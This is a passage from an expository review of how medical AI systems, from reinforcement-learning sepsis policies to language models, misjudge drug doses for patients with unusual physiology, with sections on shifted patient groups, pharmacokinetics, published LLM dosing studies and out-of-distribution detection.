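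Their paper replied to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, who had found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the clinicians under the same kind of evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the method scores a policy only on patients whose actual treatment matched it, so a no-drug policy is scored on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in this way, because it recommends more of the blood pressure drug than clinicians gave.

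This is a fair answer about the no-drug policy, but it also shows how a policy can score well because of which patients happen to match it. Matches are scarce when stays are long. The average stay in the data had about 14 steps, and if clinicians agreed with a policy half the time at each step, only about one stay of that length in 16,000 would match it throughout.

Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million stays in which patients received the treatments that clinicians usually chose. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. This close match supports the model's predictions for ordinary care but is little evidence about the rarer treatments that the policy sometimes preferred.

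Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps and to a reward that ignores dangerous drops in blood pressure during treatment. The developers agreed that four hours was coarse, but defended long-term survival as the outcome that matters to patients. Jeter and colleagues illustrated their concerns with a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low. That example is weak evidence about the AI Clinician because it came from a different model, which they had built using data from 5,366 patients who all received both fluids and the blood pressure drug. The developers described their system as far from ready to direct treatment.

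The AI Clinician is now mainly of historical interest, but later policies had the same problem. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) added a statistical test of whether one treatment's estimated value was really higher than another's. Using data from 21,189 intensive care stays, the method classified 69.9% of clinicians' actions as suboptimal with 99% confidence. Such a test can reduce the role of chance, but it can't correct for clinicians' reasons that are missing from the records, such as wet-sounding lungs that led a doctor to hold back fluid.

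### Language models

A language model produces the text that its training makes likely. It has no slope to continue and no highest or lowest clearance in its data. Most writing about a drug concerns the usual dose for the usual patient, so the model might return a standard 800 mg for the man with a clearance of 10 mL/min. It might instead apply the rule of 10 mg per mL/min and calculate 100 mg.

The model's answer can depend on wording as well as physiology. The same kidney clearance might change the dose when the user asks for an adjustment but have no effect when it appears in a long list of results. In the tramadol case, a model made the opposite error and cut a dose that the patient's kidneys could handle.

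### Tests on groups missing from the training data

Most published tests on groups missing from the training data use risk models and report AUROC, which only measures ranking. The tree in the dosing example gives its lowest dose to everyone with a clearance below 42, so it correctly ranks the man with failing kidneys as needing less than most others. That ranking would score well even though his dose is four times the right one. A steady AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a dose would be right, though a fall is still a clear warning.

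In *BEDS-Bench*, Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) trained seven types of model on one group of intensive care patients and tested them on groups left out of the training data. The models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. The adults and newborns came from a hospital in Boston, and the older children from a children's hospital in China, which also admitted some newborns.

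Models trained on adults scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on other adults. On the Chinese children they scored between 0.31 and 0.69, and three of the seven did worse than chance. A simple neural network scored lowest. In pairs of a child who died and a child who lived, it gave the higher risk to the survivor about 69% of the time. The best model on adults, a recurrent neural network, fell from 0.78 to 0.38. A Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to training patients, fell only from 0.703 to 0.685. None of the models trained on the children did better than chance on adults.

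The models trained on adults scored anywhere from 0.12 to 0.95 on the Boston newborns, and four of the seven did better than they had on adults. Only about one newborn in 200 died, so a few deaths could change these scores a lot.

Models trained on men had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 whether Avati and colleagues tested them on men or on women. Performance varied more with age. Logistic regression trained on patients aged 15 to 50 had an AUROC of 0.77 in that group but 0.61 in people over 80, and its average gap between predicted and actual risk rose from 12 to 26 percentage points. The AUROC may have fallen partly because deaths are harder to predict in very old patients.

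The children also differed from the adults in country, hospital and record-keeping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. Six of the seven models mostly received a list of the tests, drugs and other codes in each record, without the laboratory values. *BEDS-Bench* shows that models can fail badly on a new group, but it doesn't test what happens when one laboratory value moves outside its recorded range.

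In 2019, DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported a model that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.921. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, reports that the model's dataset contained 703,782 patients, 93.6% of them male.

Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, rebuilt a version of Google's system for predicting kidney injury from decision trees. Cao used records from 278,813 veterans and set aside a fifth of them to test the model. A second test used patients at the University of Michigan, half of whom were women. The model did worse for women in both tests. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports AUROCs for stage 3, a severe form of the injury, of about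 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women. The headline is slightly misleading because the test used Cao's reconstruction, not Google's own model.

Women made up only 5.7% of the training data, but that was still 10,083 patients. Cao then continued the training with Michigan patients, adding ten trees to the original 160. This largely closed the gap between the sexes at Michigan, but among veterans the model still scored just under 0.83 for men and around 0.69 for women. The drop from 0.71 to 0.69 for women veterans means little by itself, because few of them had the outcome. Only 94 women in the whole veteran dataset developed stage 3 injury during their stay, so the fifth that Cao set aside for testing probably contained about 19.

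The gap remained even when Cao selected Michigan women to resemble the women veterans in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the likely cause is that veterans' hospitals treat men and women differently. If so, the model lacks a variable that describes this care, and data from more women in another health system would not supply it. The study also excluded patients with end-stage kidney disease or a baseline creatinine above 4.0 mg/dL, so it has no results for those whose kidneys were furthest from normal.

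Other kidney-injury models have performed well at new hospitals. *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2020) reports similarly high AUROCs inside and outside the original hospital, in about 500,000 admissions across three health systems. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* describes a later model that scored 0.884 in 16,760 patients from 145 intensive care units in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy.

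*Validation of a cancer population derived AKI machine learning algorithm* (2025) tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury. The model was trained on patients at a cancer hospital and then applied to general intensive care patients, among whom the injury was much more common. It performed about as well as models built on the intensive care data. This may be because doctors define the injury by a rise in creatinine in both groups, so the main warning sign means the same thing in both. A model that chose drug doses would need much more to stay the same between the two groups.

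In 2026, *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reported AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both women and men. This is better than the veterans' model's performance for women, but the study compared subgroups and did not test the model on a sex missing from its training data. In patients with sepsis or cirrhosis, the AUROC was about 0.79, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of telling such patients apart when so many develop kidney injury.

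## How unusual physiology leads to a wrong dose

The man with failing kidneys needed 100 mg a day, and the decision tree gave him 410 mg. Here the amount was wrong, but a mistake in a dose's interval, duration or route can also harm a patient, even if the amount looks ordinary.

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking the weekly dose every day. The antibiotic gentamicin does more damage to the kidneys and inner ear the longer a patient takes it, so a daily dose that was correct at first can become an error if treatment isn't stopped. The right dose also depends on the route, because only part of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream. About 30 mg of morphine by mouth relieves as much pain as 10 mg into a vein, so a nurse who injects the oral amount gives roughly three times the right dose.

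Unusual physiology can make an ordinary prescription wrong in several of these ways. A patient whose kidneys clear a drug slowly may need the usual amount at longer intervals. Someone who has lost most of the small intestine may absorb too little from a tablet and need an injection instead.

### From clearance to concentration

Once a drug's level is steady, the body removes it as fast as it arrives. The rate of removal is clearance multiplied by concentration, so:

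average concentration = dose rate / clearance

For a drug taken by mouth, the dose rate counts only the part that reaches the bloodstream.

In the dosing example, the right dose was 10 mg a day for every mL/min of clearance. Since 1 mL/min is 1.44 L a day, this rule keeps the average concentration at about 6.9 mg/L in every patient. The man with failing kidneys clears 14.4 L a day, so he reaches that concentration on 100 mg a day. On the tree's 410 mg, he reaches about 28 mg/L.

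A system that estimates clearance and then calculates a dose makes the same kind of error. If it estimates his clearance at 40 mL/min when the true value is 10, it prescribes 400 mg, and his concentration ends up four times too high. If it underestimates clearance, the concentration ends up too low. Some young patients with severe injuries clear drugs much faster than normal. One with a clearance of 200 mL/min who gets a dose meant for 100 mL/min ends up with half the intended concentration.

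The volume of distribution affects how long the drug takes to reach its eventual average concentration, but not the average itself. Half-life is about 0.69 times the volume divided by the clearance. If the volume is 20 L, the half-life is about 6 hours at a clearance of 40 mL/min and 23 hours at 10 mL/min. The man's concentration would be about twice the target after one day and three times the target after two, and it would take four or five days to come close to four times. A blood test on the first day would therefore understate the error. If his body cleared none of the drug, the concentration would keep rising with every dose.

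The average also doesn't show the effect of the dosing interval. Suppose an antibiotic has a volume of distribution of 20 L and a half-life of two hours, and works only while its concentration is above 8 mg/L. If a patient gets 2,000 mg every 8 hours, the concentration is below that level for about half an hour before each dose. If the patient gets the same daily total as 3,000 mg every 12 hours, it is below that level for three and a half hours before each dose.

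### Too much and too little

An overdose causes harm through the drug's own effects. For example, cefepime, an antibiotic for serious infections, can cause confusion and seizures when it builds up in the body. The harm from an underdose can be harder to recognise because it comes from the untreated disease. A patient on too little antibiotic looks like a patient with a bad infection, so the natural conclusion is that the bacteria are resistant or the diagnosis is wrong.

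A drug's therapeutic range runs from the lowest concentration that works to the highest that most patients tolerate. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has a narrow range. Doctors usually aim for a blood level between about 0.6 and 1.0 mmol/L, and poisoning becomes a concern above 1.5. The kidneys remove nearly all of the lithium. If the dose is based on a fourfold overestimate of how fast they do so, a patient meant to reach 0.8 mmol/L would reach 3.2, which can be fatal. Many patients would be unharmed by the same error with a drug like penicillin.

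Potassium is another case, since too little or too much of it in the blood can stop the heart. *Don't stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint on language models and potassium dosing, warns that even small errors can cause lethal heart rhythms. It criticises a benchmark, MedAgentBench, for testing potassium doses with a single rule. A rule that raises the dose as blood potassium falls, for example, could work well for people with healthy kidneys but be dangerous for someone who passes no urine, because the kidneys remove most of the body's excess potassium.

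Unusual physiology can also change which drug concentrations are safe and effective. Older people are often more sensitive to sedatives at the same concentration, so a system could predict the concentration correctly and still recommend too high a dose.

### A creatinine level that is still rising

Hambrick and colleagues tested language models on written cases, including one about a 25-year-old, 60 kg woman who needs cefepime. Her kidneys have failed suddenly, and she has been anuric (passing almost no urine) for 24 hours. Her creatinine has risen from 1.5 mg/dL yesterday to 3.0 today.

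A clinician or a program might begin with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which dates from 1976 and is still common in drug dosing:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For women, the formula multiplies the result by 0.85. Her estimate is therefore (140 − 25) × 60 / (72 × 3.0) × 0.85, or about 27 mL/min. That would mean a serious loss of kidney function, but the estimate is still far too high.

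The kidneys clear a substance by excreting it in urine, and she is making almost no urine. Even if she passed 50 mL a day with a creatinine concentration of 100 mg/dL, she would excrete only 50 mg of creatinine a day, a clearance of about 1 mL/min.

The formula is valid only when the creatinine level is steady. Clearance then equals the rate at which the muscles produce creatinine divided by its concentration, and the formula uses age, weight and sex to estimate that rate. Her level is still rising, so the formula divides by too low a concentration and overestimates her clearance.

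Yesterday's creatinine would have given an estimate of 54 mL/min, although her kidneys were already failing. If she stays anuric and her creatinine reaches 6.0 later in the week, the formula will give 14, half of today's estimate, even though her kidney function will not have changed.

Suppose the rest of her body clears a drug at 9 mL/min. Software that adds the formula's 27 mL/min would assume a total clearance of 36 mL/min, when the true total is close to 9. Even though the software calculated correctly with a standard formula, she would get about four times the dose needed for the intended concentration.

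This mistake doesn't require machine learning, and clinicians can make it too. A model that receives only the latest creatinine, or a clearance already calculated from it, cannot correct the figure because it lacks her urine output. A language model that receives the full question is better placed to correct it, because the question includes her anuria and the doubling of her creatinine in a day.

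Assuming zero clearance from the first hour could leave her with too little antibiotic, especially if her kidneys recover. Hambrick and colleagues deliberately left it unclear whether they would, and found that most answers didn't explain how this uncertainty should affect the dose.

### Six language models and three patients

In the study, six investigators each entered the same three cases into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, OpenEvidence and Perplexity between July and September 2025. They used the free versions, although two had a Copilot subscription through their institutions.

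Besides the woman, the cases were an 11-year-old boy and the toddler on dialysis. The boy weighed 35 kg, passed no urine after complications of a bone marrow transplant, and needed the antibiotic cefepime while a machine filtered his blood. The toddler needed meropenem, a related antibiotic.

Every question asked for a dose that would keep the concentration of unbound drug above the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) throughout each day. The MIC is the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria growing. Every question also asked about a stricter target of four times the MIC.

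Before entering the cases, the group of kidney specialists, pharmacologists, pharmacists and an intensive care doctor read the literature independently and agreed on reference answers. An answer counted as full agreement if its maintenance dose, interval and infusion time all matched the reference, partial agreement if only the daily total matched, and disagreement if the total differed. The group also compared the answers with Lexicomp, the standard hospital drug reference.

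To measure consistency, one investigator per system entered each case three times in new browser sessions. The table below gives the variation in daily dose as a percentage of the lowest dose.

| System | Agreement with the researchers' reading of the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation on repetition | Answers acknowledging uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% | 9 of 18 |
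| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% | 1 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% | 6 of 18 |

Average agreement with the literature was 63%. The largest variation was 1,000%, so the highest daily dose was eleven times the lowest for the same patient, question and system. Under the steady-state relation, her average concentration would be eleven times as high on the highest dose as on the lowest.

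The question may explain part of the variation. With a continuous infusion, reaching four times the MIC takes four times the dose needed to reach the MIC, so the doses from a system that switched between these targets could vary by 300% without any arithmetic error. Switching targets would still leave much of the 1,000% variation unexplained.

The agreement scores count a small disagreement about the daily total the same as a tenfold overdose. They also count a missing recommendation as a disagreement, so a refusal lowered a system's score as much as a dangerous dose would have. Claude sometimes declined to give a dose in the repeated runs.

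At least two of the answers were dangerous under any interpretation. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine. The upper figure is the usual maximum for an adult with healthy kidneys.

Only 37% of the answers included a statement of uncertainty, and these statements were little help in deciding which answers to trust. They appeared in every answer from Claude, including those whose dose matched the researchers' answer, and in none from ChatGPT, although half of its doses did not match.

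Using pharmacology equations didn't indicate a better answer either. ChatGPT used equations for quantities such as clearance or half-life in 15 of its 18 answers, while OpenEvidence used none and agreed with the literature most often. OpenEvidence's citations were more informative, since all of its answers cited real papers that were relevant to the patient. Claude cited sources in only six answers, and in one of them the source didn't exist.

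Hambrick and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to how language models produce text. The models choose each word partly at random from the likely continuations, so the same question can lead to different doses. The researchers also argue that the models match patterns in text without any internal representation of physiology, but their results can't establish that. They judged the equations appropriate in 40 of the 42 answers that used them, so many of the errors must have come from the values, the assumptions or the steps that followed.

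### The toddler's antibiotic

One of Claude's answers about the toddler contains two errors in opposite directions. The question gives the machine's flow as 8,000 mL an hour for a body surface area of 1.73 m², the standard adult figure, but the child's is 0.3 m². Claude correctly scaled the flow down to about 1,390 mL an hour, and used a published model of meropenem to calculate her clearance, volume of distribution and half-life.

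Claude then recommended a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg a day without showing how it had reached that dose. The researchers read the literature as supporting 80 to 120 mg/kg a day, or 800 to 1,200 mg for a 10 kg child. Claude's dose was about a quarter to a half of what she needed.

The answer also gave this dose as 13 to 17 mg/kg an hour, but the correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who set the pump by the hourly figure would give her 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, roughly two and a half to five times the dose from the literature. The recommendation therefore contains an underdose in its daily figure and an overdose in its hourly one.

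Claude may have arrived at the underdose by leaving out the toddler's remaining kidney function. The bacteria in this case have an MIC of 2 mg/L, so the stricter target is 8 mg/L. If the machine cleared the drug at 1.39 L an hour and nothing else removed any, 320 to 400 mg a day would give a steady-state concentration of 9.6 to 12 mg/L, which is above the target. But the toddler is still passing 20 mL of urine an hour. If her own body cleared another 2 L an hour, the concentration would be only 3.9 to 4.9 mg/L. Claude didn't show this step, so it may have made some other mistake there instead.

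Much of Claude's calculation was right. Hambrick and colleagues worry that a partly correct answer like this could be more dangerous than none, because a hurried reader would see sensible equations and trust the dose. A specialist who checked the units would find the tenfold error within a minute. The underdose would take longer to find, because finding it requires knowing what dose the literature recommends.

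### How far the study reaches

Three cases are too few to estimate how often language models get doses wrong. The team chose hard cases with little published evidence, so 63% can't be read as a general accuracy rate. That figure is the average agreement with the team's own consensus, and it falls to about 47% when Lexicomp is the standard.

The study also did not include a comparison with clinicians working under normal conditions. The group reached its consensus with time, access to journals and several kinds of specialist. A doctor alone on a night shift might also have disagreed with that consensus, perhaps often.

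The systems are more than a year old, and newer models may do better on these cases. But a single good answer would not show that the inconsistency had gone, so a fair repeat of the test would enter each case many times and report the worst doses along with the average.

The wording of the questions is a bigger limitation for unsupervised advice. The questions specified the filter, flow rate and MIC, and requested a dose in technical terms that few patients would know. The woman at home with failing kidneys can provide almost none of this. She might get a less accurate answer because the model has less information, or a safer one because the model's answer is to see a doctor. The study doesn't test either possibility.

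### Whole prescriptions and simple sums

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2-70b one worked example and asked them for whole lists of medicines for seven other intensive care cases. Seven critical care pharmacists then reviewed each list without knowing which model had written it.

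Seven pharmacists each reviewed every model's answers to seven cases, giving 49 reviews per model. They reported at least one life-threatening recommendation in 8 reviews of GPT-4 (16%), 14 of Llama-2 (29%), 19 of GPT-3.5 (39%) and 28 of Claude-2 (57%). These percentages depend on how strict each pharmacist was. At least one pharmacist saw a life-threatening error in GPT-4's lists for three of the seven cases and in Claude-2's lists for all seven.

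One model recommended 250 mL of very concentrated salt solution for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, about eight times the usual dose of 30 mL. Only the amount was wrong; the drug, the route and the reason for giving it were all plausible.

The pharmacists made most of their changes for milder reasons, such as choosing a more convenient drug or removing one the patient didn't need. Chase and colleagues tested the models in the autumn of 2023, so the percentages are now out of date. The experiment's design is still useful because a list of ten or more medicines can contain a dangerous dose among many sensible ones, and testing one drug at a time would not measure how often that happens.

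Language models have outscored clinicians on a narrower task, calculating children's doses. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine calculations to 101 children's nurses and three models. ChatGPT-4o and Claude answered all nine correctly, while the nurses averaged 93%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, got six right and gave doses that were too low on the other three.

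In one question, a 10 kg child needs 10 mg/kg of a painkiller that comes as 1.25 g in 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and the liquid contains 250 mg per mL, so the answer is 0.4 mL. Nurses do calculations like this every day, and mistakes injure children, so reliable arithmetic would be a real benefit.

But the question supplies the dose per kilogram. For an unusual patient, working out that number is the hard part, and none of the nine questions required it. A model could score 100% here and still recommend 10 mg/kg for a child whose liver can't clear the drug. The toddler case also suggests that a model that gets the arithmetic right in a short question may still get it wrong in a long one, since Claude correctly converted the machine's flow and then misplaced a decimal point in an easier conversion.

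### Tests from 2026

OpenEvidence agreed with the literature more often than any other system in the antibiotic study. However, UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that a later study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in OpenEvidence's recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool also summarised research that didn't apply. Bergsbaken advises using such tools alongside other resources.

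The two findings are compatible, because a system can do well on three kidney cases and badly on a heart drug. Individual errors don't establish a rate, but even a low rate would matter given how much clinicians now use the tool. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a study in which the tool had 703,265 active users in June 2026, who asked an average of 39.5 questions each that month. That is about 28 million questions, so an error in one answer in 10,000 would affect about 2,800 answers a month. OpenEvidence supplied the data, and three of the study's co-authors work for the company.

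In October 2026, Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to clinicians and hospitals, tested AI models on medication doses. It reported that its new dose verification tool outperformed general-use AI models, whose answers it described as full of errors (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*).

Doximity benefits commercially from that result. Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, reports that the number of organisations buying its AI suite had risen from 165 to more than 190 in a quarter, and that reliability had become a major part of how the company competes. The company launched DoseCheck as part of that effort. The finding that popular models make dangerous dosing errors fits the independent studies, but the claim that Doximity's own tool does better needs independent testing on cases the company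 hasn't seen.

Such a tool could plausibly help. Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI* reports that Doximity credits the performance of its assistant, Doximity Ask, to a built-in drug reference and a network of 12,000 physicians who review its answers. A drug reference can flag a dose outside the published range for a given kidney function. But if the patient's true clearance is near zero, it will miss a dose that is right for a clearance of 27 mL/min, unless the software also checks whether her creatinine is stable.

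The larger comparisons of 2026 models use general clinical questions. NOHARM, a benchmark by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, used 1,100 cases and about 13,000 physician annotations to measure how often AI recommendations could harm patients. Doximity says that its assistant outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that specialised medical systems consistently beat general ones. Fierce Healthcare reports an error rate of 4.8% for Doximity's assistant. According to Fortune (2026), OpenEvidence's chief executive disputes Doximity's score because he objects to repeat testing, and he notes that the study had not been peer reviewed.

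A study in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion about specialised systems. It compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two medical systems, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The general models scored from 90.2% to 97.4% on 500 exam-style questions, and the medical systems scored 89.6% and 88.4%. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each answer also preferred the general models on 100 real questions from doctors.

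The rankings may conflict because the studies used different versions, questions and scoring. In the antibiotic study, OpenEvidence did better than older free models, on questions where access to specialist papers was especially valuable. A buyer can't safely infer from any of these rankings which system would recommend the best dose for a patient with unusual kidneys.

In NOHARM, 76.6% of the harmful errors across all the systems were omissions, according to Fortune. A dosing answer can cause harm this way even if everything in it is true. It might give the standard dose of cefepime and correctly explain that the dose depends on kidney function, but not mention that a rising creatinine makes the formula unreliable. For the woman at home, the most important omission might be not asking how much urine she has passed since yesterday.

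## Whether a system can recognise an unfamiliar patient

Software that recommends poor doses for unusual patients could still be fairly safe if it flagged those patients before recommending a dose. Out-of-distribution detection tries to do this. A detector gives each patient a score, which should be higher the less the patient resembles the training data, and flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold.

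Suppose a developer runs the detector on 1,000 ordinary patients whose records were not used in training, and 50 of them score 3.2 or more. With a threshold of 3.2, the detector will flag about 5% of ordinary patients. To find what share of unfamiliar patients it will flag, the developer would need a sample of such patients, which the records lack. Researchers instead test the detector on a group of patients withheld from training or taken from elsewhere, and the results depend heavily on which group they choose.

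Studies of these detectors usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar patient higher than a random familiar one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also report the share of familiar patients that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. That share is closer to what a clinic would notice, because it is the rate of false alarms.

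### Five kinds of score

The simplest score is the model's maximum predicted probability, which needs only the model's own output. If a model gives a patient a 0.97 probability of survival and 0.03 of death, the maximum is 0.97. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the maximum is 0.55. The detector flags patients for whom the maximum is low. This works only if the model becomes less confident on unfamiliar patients, but many neural networks become more confident on inputs far from their training data. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that a tumour classifier may give a high-confidence answer for a type of tumour that was absent from its training data. The detector can also flag familiar patients, because some patients have a 55% chance of survival even when the records contain many others like them.

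Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task, separates these two kinds of doubt. The models learn from the same kind of patients, so they tend to agree about such patients but may disagree about others. If five networks estimate a patient's risk of death at 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the standard deviation is about 0.01. If they estimate it at 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, it is about 0.29. If all five estimate it at 0.5, they rate death and survival as equally likely, but their disagreement is zero. Networks with the same design and data can also agree because they share a mistake.

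Reconstruction error is the gap between a patient's record and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses the record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. Ulmer and colleagues used one that compressed 588 inputs into 15 numbers. The rebuilt record is accurate only if the patient follows patterns that were common in training, so a large error suggests that the patient is unfamiliar.

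For the two laboratory values from earlier that tend to rise and fall together, the simplest autoencoder would keep one number, the level they share, and would rebuild a patient at (2, 2) perfectly. For a patient at (2, −2), the shared level is zero, so it would rebuild the record as (0, 0), with a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8. But it would also rebuild a patient at (6, 6) perfectly, even though both values are extremely abnormal. A more complex autoencoder might rebuild (6, 6) less accurately, which a detector needs to flag the patient, but nothing in its training guarantees that.

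Density models estimate how common each combination of values is among the training patients, and flag patients in sparse regions. One type, the normalising flow, learns a reversible transformation that turns the training data into a bell curve, where density is easy to calculate. A good density model would flag the 35 kg child in a dataset of newborns and adults, because her weight lies in the gap between two peaks. Density models can also flag patients they shouldn't. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that if the outcome being predicted is rare in the training data, the detector may treat new patients who have that outcome as unfamiliar. In their records, only 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care after discharge.

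A detector can also measure a patient's distance from the average of the training cases, as the Mahalanobis distance does, or from the nearest few. If even the ten nearest are far away, the data include nobody much like this patient. But when there are many variables, an extreme value in one of them may add little to the distance. Suppose an ordinary patient differs from the nearest training patient by one standard deviation on each of 70 measurements. The distance is √70, or about 8.4. If one difference grows to five standard deviations, which could be deadly, the distance rises only to √94, or about 9.7. Many detectors therefore measure distance between the numbers that a network computes on the way to its prediction, which give more weight to whatever was useful for its task.

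### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's answer, with a stated probability that the range contains the correct answer. It works with any model, even an inaccurate one. For a model that recommends doses, a developer takes 99 calibration patients whose correct doses are known and sorts the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 10 mg, the range for a new patient is the model's dose plus or minus 10 mg.

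The new patient brings the total to 100. If these 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It then has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, so the range has a 95% chance of containing the right dose.

The man with failing kidneys is not exchangeable with the calibration patients, because his clearance is far below all of theirs and his error is bound to be the largest. He needs 100 mg, but the decision tree would give a dose of 410 mg, with a range of 400 to 420 mg and a 95% guarantee.

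Even for exchangeable patients, the guarantee is an average over all patients. If 2.1% of patients have end-stage kidney disease, as in the data behind GLUCOSE, the ranges could miss the right dose for all of them and still contain it for 95% of patients overall, as long as they contained it for about 97% of the rest.

Conformal methods can also set a detector's threshold. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) describes this as calibrating the decision after choosing a score. For example, the detector might flag a patient if fewer than 5% of the calibration patients scored at least as high. That limits false alarms to about 5% of ordinary patients, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of unfamiliar ones.

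### Tests on intensive care records, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues tested a wide range of scores for detecting unfamiliar patients on models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used data on 18,094 patients from Boston and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. When they multiplied one value in a patient's record by 10 to 10,000, most classifiers became more confident. The AUROC for telling altered records from genuine ones fell far below 0.5, which means the scores usually rated the altered record as more familiar.

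Four methods resisted this. Two of them, the autoencoder and a simple density model, don't depend on a classifier's confidence. The other two were an ensemble whose members the researchers had trained to differ from one another, and a network that learns a range for each of its weights. That network predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.63 when most of the others reached 0.85. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it detected corrupted records mainly because it had fitted the ordinary ones badly.

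They also removed groups of patients from the training data and checked whether the detectors flagged them. These groups included newborns, emergency admissions, patients with kidney failure, epilepsy or thyroid disorders, and patients of a particular sex or ethnicity. Only the newborns stood out clearly. Some of these failures are less serious than they look, because a woman's record may closely resemble those of many men, and a model trained on men may predict well for her. Failing to flag patients with kidney failure is more serious if the system chooses doses.

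In 2023, Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a larger benchmark, comparing seven density methods and 17 scores that attach to an existing classifier, using three neural network designs. They trained on either eICU, which covers many US hospitals, or MIMIC-IV, which covers one in Boston. The table gives the best AUROC any method reached and the AUROC of maximum predicted probability with a simple network.

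| Unfamiliar cases | Best method, eICU | Best method, MIMIC-IV | Maximum probability, eICU | Maximum probability, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Younger patients, after training on over-70s | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

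The paper concludes that detection is nearly solved for "far" cases and still open for "near" ones. Here "far" means that a patient comes from another dataset, with other hospitals, equipment and record-keeping habits. An unremarkable patient from that dataset counts as far, but a man with a clearance of 10 mL/min would not if he were in the hospital where the model learned its doses. So an AUROC of 1.00 in the top row is little evidence that a detector would notice extreme physiology.

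The age test has the opposite flaw. Patients on either side of its cut-off may hardly differ, so a score near 0.5 partly reflects how little there is to detect. The test that multiplies values is the fairest of the four, because the change is real and large. Even on this test, the best methods did not reach 0.95. One reason may be that multiplying a value near zero hardly changes it.

The best scores also overstate how well the field can recognise unfamiliar patients, because nobody can know in advance which method will do best. A normalising flow scored perfectly when the familiar patients came from eICU and the unfamiliar ones came from the other dataset. In MIMIC-IV, when the familiar patients had started in the heart unit and the unfamiliar ones in other units, the same method scored 0.32, while the best method scored 0.80.

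The most encouraging early results came from a single hospital in Amsterdam, where Zadorozhny and colleagues found that a normalising flow flagged Covid-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, although its training data contained no such patients. The AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or raise blood pressure. These patients were all close to the training data in that they came from the same intensive care unit.

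The results are less surprising given that patients on those drugs are very sick, so many of their values differ at once. The Covid-19 records also came from a separate collection that Dutch hospitals built during the pandemic, years after the training records, so some of the difference may come from how staff recorded the data. The groups were small, with 130 confirmed Covid-19 patients and 57 patients on one of the heart drugs. Still, the results are evidence that a detector can flag a new severe disease from ordinary measurements.

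### Results from 2025 and 2026

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, still describes near cases as more challenging than far ones. Newer studies have found further problems with the detectors and with the tests.

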